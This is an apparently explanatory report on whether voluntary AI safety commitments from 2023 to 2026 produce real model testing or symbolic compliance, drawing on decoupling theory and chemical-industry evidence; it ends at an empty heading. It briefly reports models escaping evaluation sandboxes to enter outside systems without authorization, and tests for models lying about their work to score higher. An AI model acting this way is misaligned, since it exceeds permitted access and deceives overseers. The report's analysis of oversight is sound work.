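# Do voluntary AI safety commitments produce substantive testing or symbolic compliance?

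## What companies promised about testing, 2023 to 2026

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise from an AI developer, to a government or to the public, about how it will handle the dangers of its products. Breaking the promise carries no legal penalty of its own. Since July 2023 the leading developers have made several such commitments, and testing is central to nearly all of them. The companies promise to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and to let outsiders do so too. In one of the commitments, they also promise to hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough.

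Three sets of pledges matter most. Companies made the White House commitments in July 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In September 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Donald Trump. The pledges mainly concern frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

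### How developers test a model

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure what the model can do. Testers might give it several hundred questions about handling viruses in a laboratory, or put it in a replica of a company's network and record how far it breaks in. Other evaluations measure how the model behaves, such as whether it lies about its work when lying would get it a higher score. Testers also evaluate safeguards, such as the filters that should stop a model from helping with a weapon.

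In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model cause harm or break its rules. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Because red-teamers improvise, they can find weaknesses that nobody thought to cover in a fixed set of questions. But if a red team finds nothing, that result means little unless readers also know how skilled its members were, how long they had and what access the company gave them.

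Third-party testing is evaluation by a body outside the developer, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a contractor. The word "external" in a pledge is looser and can cover both a government laboratory with weeks of access and a handful of specialists whom the company pays for a few days.

Companies write and publish two kinds of document about their tests. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangers it tests for, which results count as too risky and what it will do if it gets those results. A system card, which some companies call a model card or model report, is a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, published with the model.

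A hypothetical company's framework says it would be intolerable for a model to let people without scientific training produce a dangerous pathogen. Before release, staff evaluate the model's biological knowledge, and it scores high. The company adds filters, and red-teamers try to get past them. Managers then judge how much risk remains, decide whether to release the model, and describe the tests in the system card. A promise "to test" can refer to any of these steps, and a company can complete all of them after setting the threshold for "intolerable" so high that no result would reach it.

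### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies agreed to eight pledges at President Joe Biden's White House on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

The first commitment is to internal and external red-teaming. The signatories promised to build a detailed red-teaming regime, drawing on independent experts, for all major public releases within the pledge's scope. They promised particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the effects of models using tools or controlling physical systems, models that could copy themselves, and bias and discrimination. Two other commitments also relate to testing. Companies would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, and they would publish reports on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits and the safety evaluations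 behind the release. The remaining five concern information sharing, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the marking of AI-generated content, research on social risks, and the use of AI to address large social problems.

Pledges that refer to particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read strictly, they exclude a new model that only equalled the best on the market. The list also sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, so a developer could red-team a model, find something alarming, release it anyway and still have kept the letter of the red-teaming pledge. Companies promised to publish results on dangerous abilities only as far as they could do so responsibly, and that judgement was left to them. The document names no one to check whether companies keep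 their pledges.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul pledge filled the largest of those gaps. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organizations had agreed to it, and more had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, has the full text under the same title (2024). The text lists all eight White House pledges, in nearly the same words, as "current best practices". The red-teaming pledge now concerns "severe and novel threats".

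The safety framework was new. Each signatory promised to publish one by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". It would also explain how it chose them, give specific examples, and describe what it would do when a model approached or crossed one. The signatories' strongest promise was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold.

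Neither the White House list of 2023 nor the accord of 2026 has anything like this clause. In principle, an outsider could catch a company breaking it. According to a footnote, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." But the company makes each judgement that leads up to a breach. It picks the threshold and runs or commissions the tests. Companies may then go ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds".

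The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in AGORA's copy, qualifying testing before and during training, the use of results from internal and external evaluations, home governments' role in setting thresholds, and the confidential sharing of details with those governments. It does not qualify risk assessment before deployment, which is therefore the firmest testing duty in the document. A company could cite the qualifier to defend skipping outside evaluators, but not to defend releasing a frontier model without assessing its risks.

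Signatories must also explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing risks and in checking that the company follows its own framework. A company could meet this requirement by stating that no outsider takes part. Signatories may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They may also change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why, and several have since rewritten their frameworks.

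### The accord of September 2026

By the time of the next White House pledge, testing itself had caused problems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

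On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short text known as both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI. Much of the text came from the companies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea and circulated the draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support, according to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

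Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, gives the four points close to their full wording:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, that is, whether they act as their developers intend. The controls apply during training and deployment and cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
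2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

The accord goes beyond the 2023 list in its duty to fix problems and its standing role for an outsider. But in the wording that Webindia123 reports, the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", and a weak control can meet that standard. The choice between "auditor" and "evaluator" also leaves the extent of testing unclear, since an auditor may only inspect procedures and records, whereas an evaluator would normally test the model. The four points set no risk thresholds, do not require companies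 to publish results and include no promise to withhold a dangerous model. On the decision to release, the accord is weaker than what four of its six signatories, and xAI as well, had accepted at Seoul.

The rest of the text uses tentative language. Infosecurity Magazine reports that companies "should" establish the four layers, though the text ends by stating flatly that the signatories are committed to them whether or not the law requires it. The signatories add that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported the next day, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that the White House had announced no mechanism to enforce it.

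The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, handles oversight for the government. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it had adopted a charter by mid-October. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it told AI companies to report incidents.

The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the White House statement that followed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and to announce how it will implement its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies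 "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division.

These are the most precise deadlines in any of the pledges, and they are mostly for setting up a system of checks. The auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards are due. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. In early December, none of the dates had passed yet.

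### The Paris declaration of November 2026

Nine governments and nine companies signed another pledge on 9 November 2026, after the accord but before its deadlines. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the text. The United States, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies on both this list of signatories and the White House list.

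On testing, the declaration begins by committing all signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, and to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The testing commitment for developers of frontier models is much weaker. These developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that changed nothing about its outside testing could plausibly claim to comply. They also promise, without any such qualifier, to maintain ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

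### Who signed, and who checks

| Pledge | Companies | What would count as fulfilment | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. July 2024: Apple | Internal and external red-teaming of major new models in scope; public reports on their abilities, limits and safety evaluations | No named body |
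| Seoul commitments, 2024 | At launch: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu. More by February 2025 | A published framework with thresholds; risk assessment before deployment; no development or deployment if risk stays above the threshold | The company itself; outsiders only as far as it involves them |
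| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal team and external auditor by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027; board review intended by the same date | The company's team and board committee, and an auditor it hires; the federal task force meets signatories |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia | Disclosure of abilities, limits and known risks; support for independent evaluation "where appropriate"; means of shutdown | National authorities in general terms; no named inspector |

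Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the White House, Seoul and 2026 pledges at launch, so they have the longest record of conduct to examine.

Testing is substantive if it could reveal a serious danger and its results can change what the company does. Compliance is symbolic if a company adopts the visible signs of a promise, such as a framework or an auditor's name, without changing the conduct that the promise is about. The pledges allow both, and more evaluations and longer system cards would not settle whether testing became substantive.

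If testing did change, the pledges may not have been the cause. Netscape's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had promised them before. The same doubt applies to the earlier pledges. Companies also had customers to reassure, rivals to match and, more recently, binding laws to obey, and any of these might have led them to test more without signing anything.

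## Theories of why formal policy and practice come apart

Organizations often adopt a policy because outsiders expect one, and then carry on much as before. Sociologists have studied this pattern since the 1970s, mainly in schools, hospitals, large employers and firms that sign environmental standards. They disagree about how long the gap between policy and practice lasts and whether closing it does any good. Their explanations lead to different predictions about what an AI developer will do after promising to test its models.

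### Policies that win legitimacy

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) distinguishes an organization's daily work from its formal structure, meaning the departments, programmes, stated goals and written policies that an outsider would find on paper. Field researchers kept finding organizations in which people often broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and made inspection too vague to control much. These findings fitted badly with the assumption of most earlier theorists, following Max Weber, that organizations build formal structures because they are the most efficient way to coordinate complicated work.

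Meyer and Rowan attributed the gap between formal policy and practice to organizations' need for legitimacy, the belief among outsiders that an organization is properly run. People share ideas about what a responsible organization should have, such as a personnel department, a safety programme or a research unit. The two sociologists called these ideas "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether the structure works in a given case, though a myth in this sense may be true. Adopting the expected structures keeps an organization from looking negligent, makes it easier to attract money and support, and gives it an answer when someone questions its conduct.

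One of their examples is no-smoking signs, which a firm needs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. Another is an economic analysis that nobody may read or believe. It reassures investors about a plan beforehand, and if the plan fails, managers can cite the analysis to show that they acted prudently. A developer could use a safety evaluation the same way after an accident.

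When an organization adopts a structure for the sake of legitimacy, the general rules often suit particular tasks badly, and following them takes time and money. If managers checked closely whether the work matched the policy, they would mostly produce a public record of failures. So they loosen the connection between the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers delegate the work to professionals without watching them closely, and they describe goals as activities instead of results ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"). They also collect little information about results and continue inspections only as a ceremony.

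A testing policy could decouple from practice in any of these ways. A policy can commit a company to an activity, such as red-teaming, or to a result, such as finding out whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A company can carry out the activity and still fail to achieve the result. The White House's 2023 list of commitments asked mostly for activities.

Meyer and Rowan also expected organizations to avoid inspection, because it implies that people may be incompetent or dishonest and because it sometimes uncovers problems. They expected outsiders to cooperate in this. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies often accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because this is more stable than checking. A government that has celebrated a pledge at a public ceremony has its own reasons not to examine closely how companies keep it.

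A gap between formal policy and practice doesn't require bad faith. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence such ceremonies produce is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff often work hard behind the formal structure to make things go well. A safety team might therefore do good testing that its company's written policy barely describes. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society better or worse overall.

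Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be most common where an organization's output is hard to judge. When customers can judge the product, as car buyers can, organizations have to keep their work under control. Schools, research units and government offices produce things that are hard to appraise, so they depend more on appearing to be well run. An AI developer fits both descriptions. Its customers soon find out whether a model writes good code, but they cannot tell whether the company's tests would have caught a model that could help with a biological attack. By Meyer and Rowan's reasoning, the company might keep close control over the quality of its models' code but only loose control over its safety testing.

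The 1977 article has no dataset, only theory, illustrations and suggestions for research, such as an experiment on whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include economic projections. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) later drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations for *Faking it or muddling through*. They found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers knowingly faked compliance where outsiders could not see what the firm was doing. In other cases, the gap emerged without anyone planning it, as managers muddled through conflicting demands. If an AI company's testing falls short of its policy, the shortfall alone does not show whether managers faked compliance or muddled through.

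### Policies that people follow and that still fail

Since Meyer and Rowan wrote, audits and transparency rules have made it harder for organizations to ignore their own policies. Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) reviews the research with this change in mind and distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization carries out its formal policy only partly or not at all. In means-ends decoupling, the organization carries out the policy faithfully, but the policy does little to achieve its intended goal.

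Bromley and Powell argued that means-ends decoupling had become the more common and more consequential kind, and that scholars had overlooked it. They expected it where the link between an activity and its goal is hard to see. Organizations in that position still monitor and evaluate their work. Their internal structures grow more complex, they reform themselves constantly, and they often divert resources from their core goals. In an AI company this might mean a growing compliance department, a safety framework that changes every year, and skilled testers who spend their time on paperwork. Bromley and Powell based their claim that this kind is now more common on a reading of existing studies, not on a count of cases.

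Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argued that making a policy stricter, the usual remedy when nobody follows it, can defeat the policy's purpose in what he called opaque fields. In these fields, observers struggle to see what participants do, to link a policy to its outcomes and to measure the results. Wijen argued that fields are opaque because causes interact in complicated ways, participants work in many different ways, and much of their behaviour is out of sight.

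Tests for dangerous abilities meet all three conditions. Whether a model causes harm depends on its users, its safeguards and the tools around it. Developers test in different ways and do most of the testing in-house.

People who write standards for an opaque field have good reason to be strict. Vague rules confuse participants who want to comply and make it easier for others to pretend they do. Wijen noted that the more valuable a label is, the more it attracts firms that want its benefits without meeting its requirements. Standard-setters therefore write concrete, uniform rules, attach rewards and penalties, monitor participants and teach everyone the same "best practices". These measures improve compliance, but the uniformity prevents participants from adjusting to circumstances the rule-writers did not foresee, or from using a better method than the approved one.

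His main examples come from Fairtrade, a label for goods produced under decent conditions. Farmers who obeyed its rules could end up further from that goal. Fairtrade bans child labour outright, but small farmers told critics of the scheme that enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income and therefore its children's chances of going to school. Fairtrade also required small farmers to organize in cooperatives, and the same critics said this worsened exploitation by established cocoa bosses.

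Wijen argued that the remedies for the two kinds of decoupling conflict. Tighter rules reduce policy-practice decoupling but may increase means-ends decoupling, and looser rules do the reverse. He thought standard-setters could reduce this conflict, but not remove it, by studying side effects before setting a rule, selecting and training participants who share the goal, and combining a few universal principles with versions adapted to local conditions. He did not expect the conflict in transparent fields such as athletics, where strict drug tests need not undermine fair competition.

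Wijen's paper is also conceptual. The studies of sustainability standards he cites disagree, with some finding benefits and others little effect or even harm, and his most vivid cases come from opponents of a single scheme. This is weak support for a general law. It is easier to accept the narrower claim that the simplest test to audit may be a poor way to find new dangers. If every developer had to put the same 500 questions to every model, an auditor could confirm in an afternoon that they had done so, but a model that was dangerous in a way the questions missed would still pass. Wijen raises a similar question about exams, asking whether students with high marks are brighter or just better at the "examination game".

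### Companies that define their own compliance

Meyer and Rowan mostly treated outsiders' expectations as something an organization has to meet. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how organizations shape those expectations.

Edelman's 1992 article examined American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin without clearly defining "discrimination". *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the organization theory podcast Talking About Organizations, explains in its summary of the article that employers therefore had to work out what the word meant and measure their own compliance. Edelman argued that employers get the power to define compliance when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results and is weakly enforced. Employers responded by creating visible structures, such as equal-opportunity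 offices and written anti-discrimination rules. Edelman called these symbolic structures and used a survey of American employers to trace how they spread.

Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) argues that part of the law's meaning comes from the organizations it is supposed to govern, which Edelman called the endogeneity of law. Lawyers and personnel managers who advise employers on what the law demands come to recommend the same few structures, such as policies and complaints procedures. Managers then come to treat discrimination as an ordinary management problem, so they handle a complaint about unequal treatment as a case of poor communication. As the structures become common, employees and their lawyers also begin to see them as what the law requires. Finally, judges take the existence of a policy or complaints procedure as evidence that the employer behaved fairly, without asking whether it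 worked.

A symbolic structure in Edelman's sense can still do some good. Some complaints offices, for example, protect employees. Edelman worried that judges stop distinguishing these offices from ineffective ones.

AI companies have had similar chances to define compliance. They supplied much of the wording of the 2026 accord, and the Paris declaration ties their support for outside evaluation to their existing practices.

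Still, Edelman studied a binding law, under which judges could defer to employers. A voluntary pledge has no judge, so the deference would have to come from auditors, government officials, customers and journalists. Her mechanism would apply if an auditor hired under the 2026 accord compared a company's conduct only with the company's own standards, and officials then cited the audit as evidence that the company's models were safe.

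### Promises that become binding

Schools were one of Meyer and Rowan's main examples of decoupling, and one of the best-known counterexamples also comes from a school. *The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett 2010) draws on long observation of an urban elementary school in the United States. The school had accepted in principle that teachers should be accountable for how they teach and what pupils achieve, but this had barely affected classroom practice. Then a new principal began enforcing accountability. Hallett called this recoupling, the process by which loosely linked policy and practice become tightly linked.

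Teachers lost routines they had relied on and no longer knew what the school expected of them. Many resisted, and the school went through turmoil. Hallett's study shows that a ceremonial policy can become a real one when someone with authority decides to enforce it. Because the study covered only one school, it does not show how often that happens. It also does not settle whether the pupils learned more, since it was about conflict among adults.

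Recoupling can also be brief. Duncan and co-authors studied principals who had to carry out state-mandated teacher evaluations. To spare teachers stress, principals often let them put on a "dog and pony show" during the formal evaluation, teaching as district policy required instead of as they normally did. The researchers called this "instantiated recoupling" because policy and practice matched only while the evaluation lasted. An AI developer could do something similar by testing one prominent model thoroughly while a government institute was watching and testing its other releases lightly.

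Hallett's principal had the power to enforce a policy, but Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that words can change conduct with less enforcement. Companies often announce ideals of corporate social responsibility (CSR) that they do not yet meet. Critics call this hypocrisy, but the three scholars replied that such announcements can help bring about the conduct they describe. Employees can appeal to an announced ideal when they argue with their managers, and outsiders can hold the company to it. If critics punished companies for every ideal they had not yet met, companies would promise only what they already did. This argument is also conceptual and draws on theories of how people act by speaking. The three scholars did not measure whether companies that talked more ambitiously went on to behave better.

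Meyer and Rowan had judged it risky for a company to promise reform, because doing so implies that its present structure is inadequate. Christensen and his co-authors suggest that the discomfort of admitting this might push the company to change.

In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (2012), Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard under which banks assess the environmental and social risks of large projects they finance. They examined how people involved with the standard talked about it, and argued that public commitment had gradually trapped the banks, even though critics had dismissed the principles as window dressing. In their account, a bank that had presented itself as responsible could not easily ignore the standard without looking hypocritical ("moral entrapment"), and each small concession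 made the next harder to refuse ("creeping commitment"). Their evidence was qualitative and concerned how commitment took hold inside the industry; they did not measure whether rivers or villages near the projects fared any better.

Wijen notes that Bromley and Powell, like earlier reviewers, thought symbolic adoption tends to become substantive over time. He agrees that training and regular contact with a standard's goals help, but thinks it naive to expect firms that join purely for advantage to come to believe in those goals.

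Entrapment depends on people who remember the promise and make it hard to abandon. The banks had campaigners watching them. AI developers have critics too, as well as employees who care about the subject, but the pledges carry no penalties, so developers can back out fairly easily. Entrapment also takes time, so a disappointing first year would not refute the theory, but several years without stricter testing would make it hard to believe.

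### Four questions for a testing programme

These theories locate failure at different points between the promise and the decision to release a model. Four questions cover those points.

**Did the company run the test?** This question checks for policy-practice decoupling. A good answer gives the model version, the dates, the testers and what they tried. It also covers less prominent releases and models used only internally, because a company that tests only when outsiders are watching has only partly kept its commitment.

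**Could the test have found a serious danger?** This question checks for means-ends decoupling. One way to answer it is to suppose the model was dangerous and ask what the testers would have seen. That depends on their skill, time and access, whether safeguards blocked them, and whether the tasks resembled the harm in question.

Safety testing can affect a release only if the results arrive before it and reach the managers who set the launch date. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to decouple their departments from each other as well as from the work, so even good testers may have no influence over what the company does with their results. The best evidence that testing affects decisions is a case in which a bad result changed the company's plans, for example by delaying a release or causing a feature to be withdrawn.

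Whether a pledge led a company to run a test is a separate question from how good the test was. If customers would have insisted on the same test anyway, the pledge did not cause it.

A company can run the test it promised but design it so poorly that it is unlikely to find danger. In an invented example, a developer called Northmere has promised to have outside experts test whether each major model can help people develop biological weapons. Three weeks before a release, it hires four biologists for five days. They ask the model 400 written questions, most adapted from textbooks. The model's safety filters are on, so it refuses about half the questions, and the biologists have no time to look for ways around the filters. Nobody asks it to diagnose a failed laboratory procedure, although that is where an amateur would most need help. Northmere reports in the system card that independent experts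 tested the model on 400 questions and found no significant risk.

Every statement in that system card is true, and an auditor who asked for the contracts, questions and answers would find them in order. But the test would probably have given the same result for a model that could guide an amateur through a difficult procedure.

Northmere learned little from its test, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose that before the test there was a 20% chance that the model could give serious help, and that the test would flag only one dangerous model in ten and never a harmless one. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8), or about 18%. With a test that caught nine dangerous models in ten, a clean result would have lowered the chance to about 2%, but the system card could have been nearly identical.

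Northmere could improve the test by giving the biologists several weeks and a version of the model without filters. It could also set amateurs a realistic but harmless laboratory task, let half of them use the model and compare the two groups. These changes would cost more, but the company would look no more compliant with its promise to people outside it.

What happened next would help distinguish the theories. If officials praised the test and nobody asked about its design, that would fit Meyer and Rowan's theory. If other developers copied the 400 questions and auditors began to ask for them by name, Northmere's routine would have become the definition of compliance, as in Edelman's account. If a journalist quoted the company's promise back to it and Northmere paid for a six-week test the following year, that would look like entrapment.

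### Observations that would support each theory

| Theory | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-practice decoupling | Companies publish similar policies but test very differently; they skip promised tests or keep inspectors at a distance | Companies run the promised tests even on models that get little attention, and let outsiders check |
| Means-ends decoupling | Companies run every promised test and write longer reports, yet serious problems keep appearing first after release | Tests regularly find serious problems that the developer did not expect |
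| Trade-off between compliance and achievement | As test rules become more uniform, developers drop open-ended testing and models pass while new dangers go unnoticed | Uniform rules and the discovery of new dangers increase together |
| Symbolic structures | Officials or auditors accept a framework or an audit as proof of safety without asking how well it works | Outside bodies set their own standard and reject company routines that fall short |
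| Recoupling | A manager, board or new safety lead enforces a neglected policy, and product teams complain about the cost | Practice matches policy only during inspections |
| Aspirational talk and entrapment | Employees or critics cite the promise, and the company then tests more strictly at some cost to itself | The company drops or weakens the promise when it becomes expensive, and pays little for doing so |

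Some observations fit more than one row. A company that rewrites its safety framework may be reforming endlessly, as Bromley and Powell would expect, or correcting a rule that did not work, as Wijen would recommend. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether the new version made dangerous results easier to find or harder to act on.

Published policies and system cards are the easiest evidence for outsiders to get, but they are part of a company's formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan would expect to look respectable whether or not the testing was good. Better evidence comes from events that the company would not have staged for show, such as an embarrassing result it published, an outside tester's public disagreement, or a launch it postponed because of a test.

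## Evidence from voluntary programmes in other industries

Researchers have studied voluntary programmes in older industries by comparing companies that joined with those that did not. The best-known is Responsible Care, which American chemical makers set up in 1989. Its members did not cut pollution faster than other companies, though they may have had fewer serious accidents. Other research, including a randomized trial in India, helps explain when promises and audits change what companies do.

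### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one careless firm could damage every firm's reputation. The industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

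Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies what to do but set no level of performance. For example, the pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox (2000) pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

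Voluntary programmes can fail in several ways. Companies with poor records may join to hide them (adverse selection). Members may do less than they promised once they have the good reputation that comes with joining (moral hazard). Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, which can arise because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails.

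King and Lenox looked for these problems in the yearly reports that American factories must file on their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Without this adjustment, a maker of industrial gases would look cleaner than a maker of synthetic fibres even if it ran its plants carelessly.

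Large firms, well-known firms and firms that polluted heavily for their size and sector were more likely to join. Because members started out dirtier, comparing their pollution levels with non-members' would have been biased against the programme, so King and Lenox compared yearly improvement, allowing for each firm's starting score, size, public visibility and sector.

Members improved slightly more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. In a second analysis, King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between firms. The estimate was still negative but no longer significant. This analysis relied on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had slowed its members' improvement,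 and more confident that it had not sped it up.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so anyone looking only at the total could have credited Responsible Care. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He and King had also suggested that the programme might have helped indirectly, by turning critics' attention to the companies outside it.

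The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger thought that King and Lenox's study had not fully accounted for which firms join. If firms join because they find pollution hard to cut, their slow progress is weak evidence of the programme's effect. In an early draft of their own study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they also criticized King and Lenox's data on output. Companies filled in the forms so inconsistently that a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

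The economists needed something that made a firm more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying, so they used the circumstances of the firm's other plants. If local politics force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but New Jersey's politics do not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. The method would fail if Dow applied what it learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant, so the economists had to assume that such transfers were unimportant.

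*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimates that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found no reduction on average and increases of 7% to 9% in a few versions of the analysis. Estimates that vary this much are a poor guide to how much harm the programme did, if any. But neither version found that joining reduced pollution, nor did King and Lenox.

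Responsible Care is only one programme. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some researchers find voluntary pollution programmes quite effective, while others, "with equal conviction", find them useless or counterproductive.

### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists found that Responsible Care did help with safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12 at other plants. But members may have run more dangerous plants to begin with, so the economists estimated how many accidents those plants would have had without the programme.

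Air pollution law requires companies that emit certain hazardous pollutants to install control equipment, whether or not they join Responsible Care. The programme's pollution code therefore costs them little extra, so they are more likely to join for the publicity. Equipment that cleans the air leaving a plant should not affect whether a pressure vessel bursts inside it. Using this difference between firms covered by the law and other firms, the economists estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

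The true effect was probably smaller than this estimate. In their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report that the estimate was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and that they found no significant effect on fatal accidents. The estimate also implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants, almost four times the actual rate at other plants. When they instead compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. Even that would have saved about $180 million a year.

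The economists attributed the different results for accidents and pollution to companies' financial incentives. An accident brings legal claims and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some accidents by being more careful. Responsible Care encouraged such care through yearly reports signed by chief executives, pressure from leading firms on laggards at regional meetings, and safety audits that plants carried out themselves. Cutting pollution took expensive new equipment, and companies might gain little from reducing several pollutants that the law did not cover.

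If this explanation is right, companies keep the parts of a voluntary promise that also serve their own interests. An AI developer would then favour tests for faults that customers notice over long searches for rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

### Scrutiny by regulators and customers

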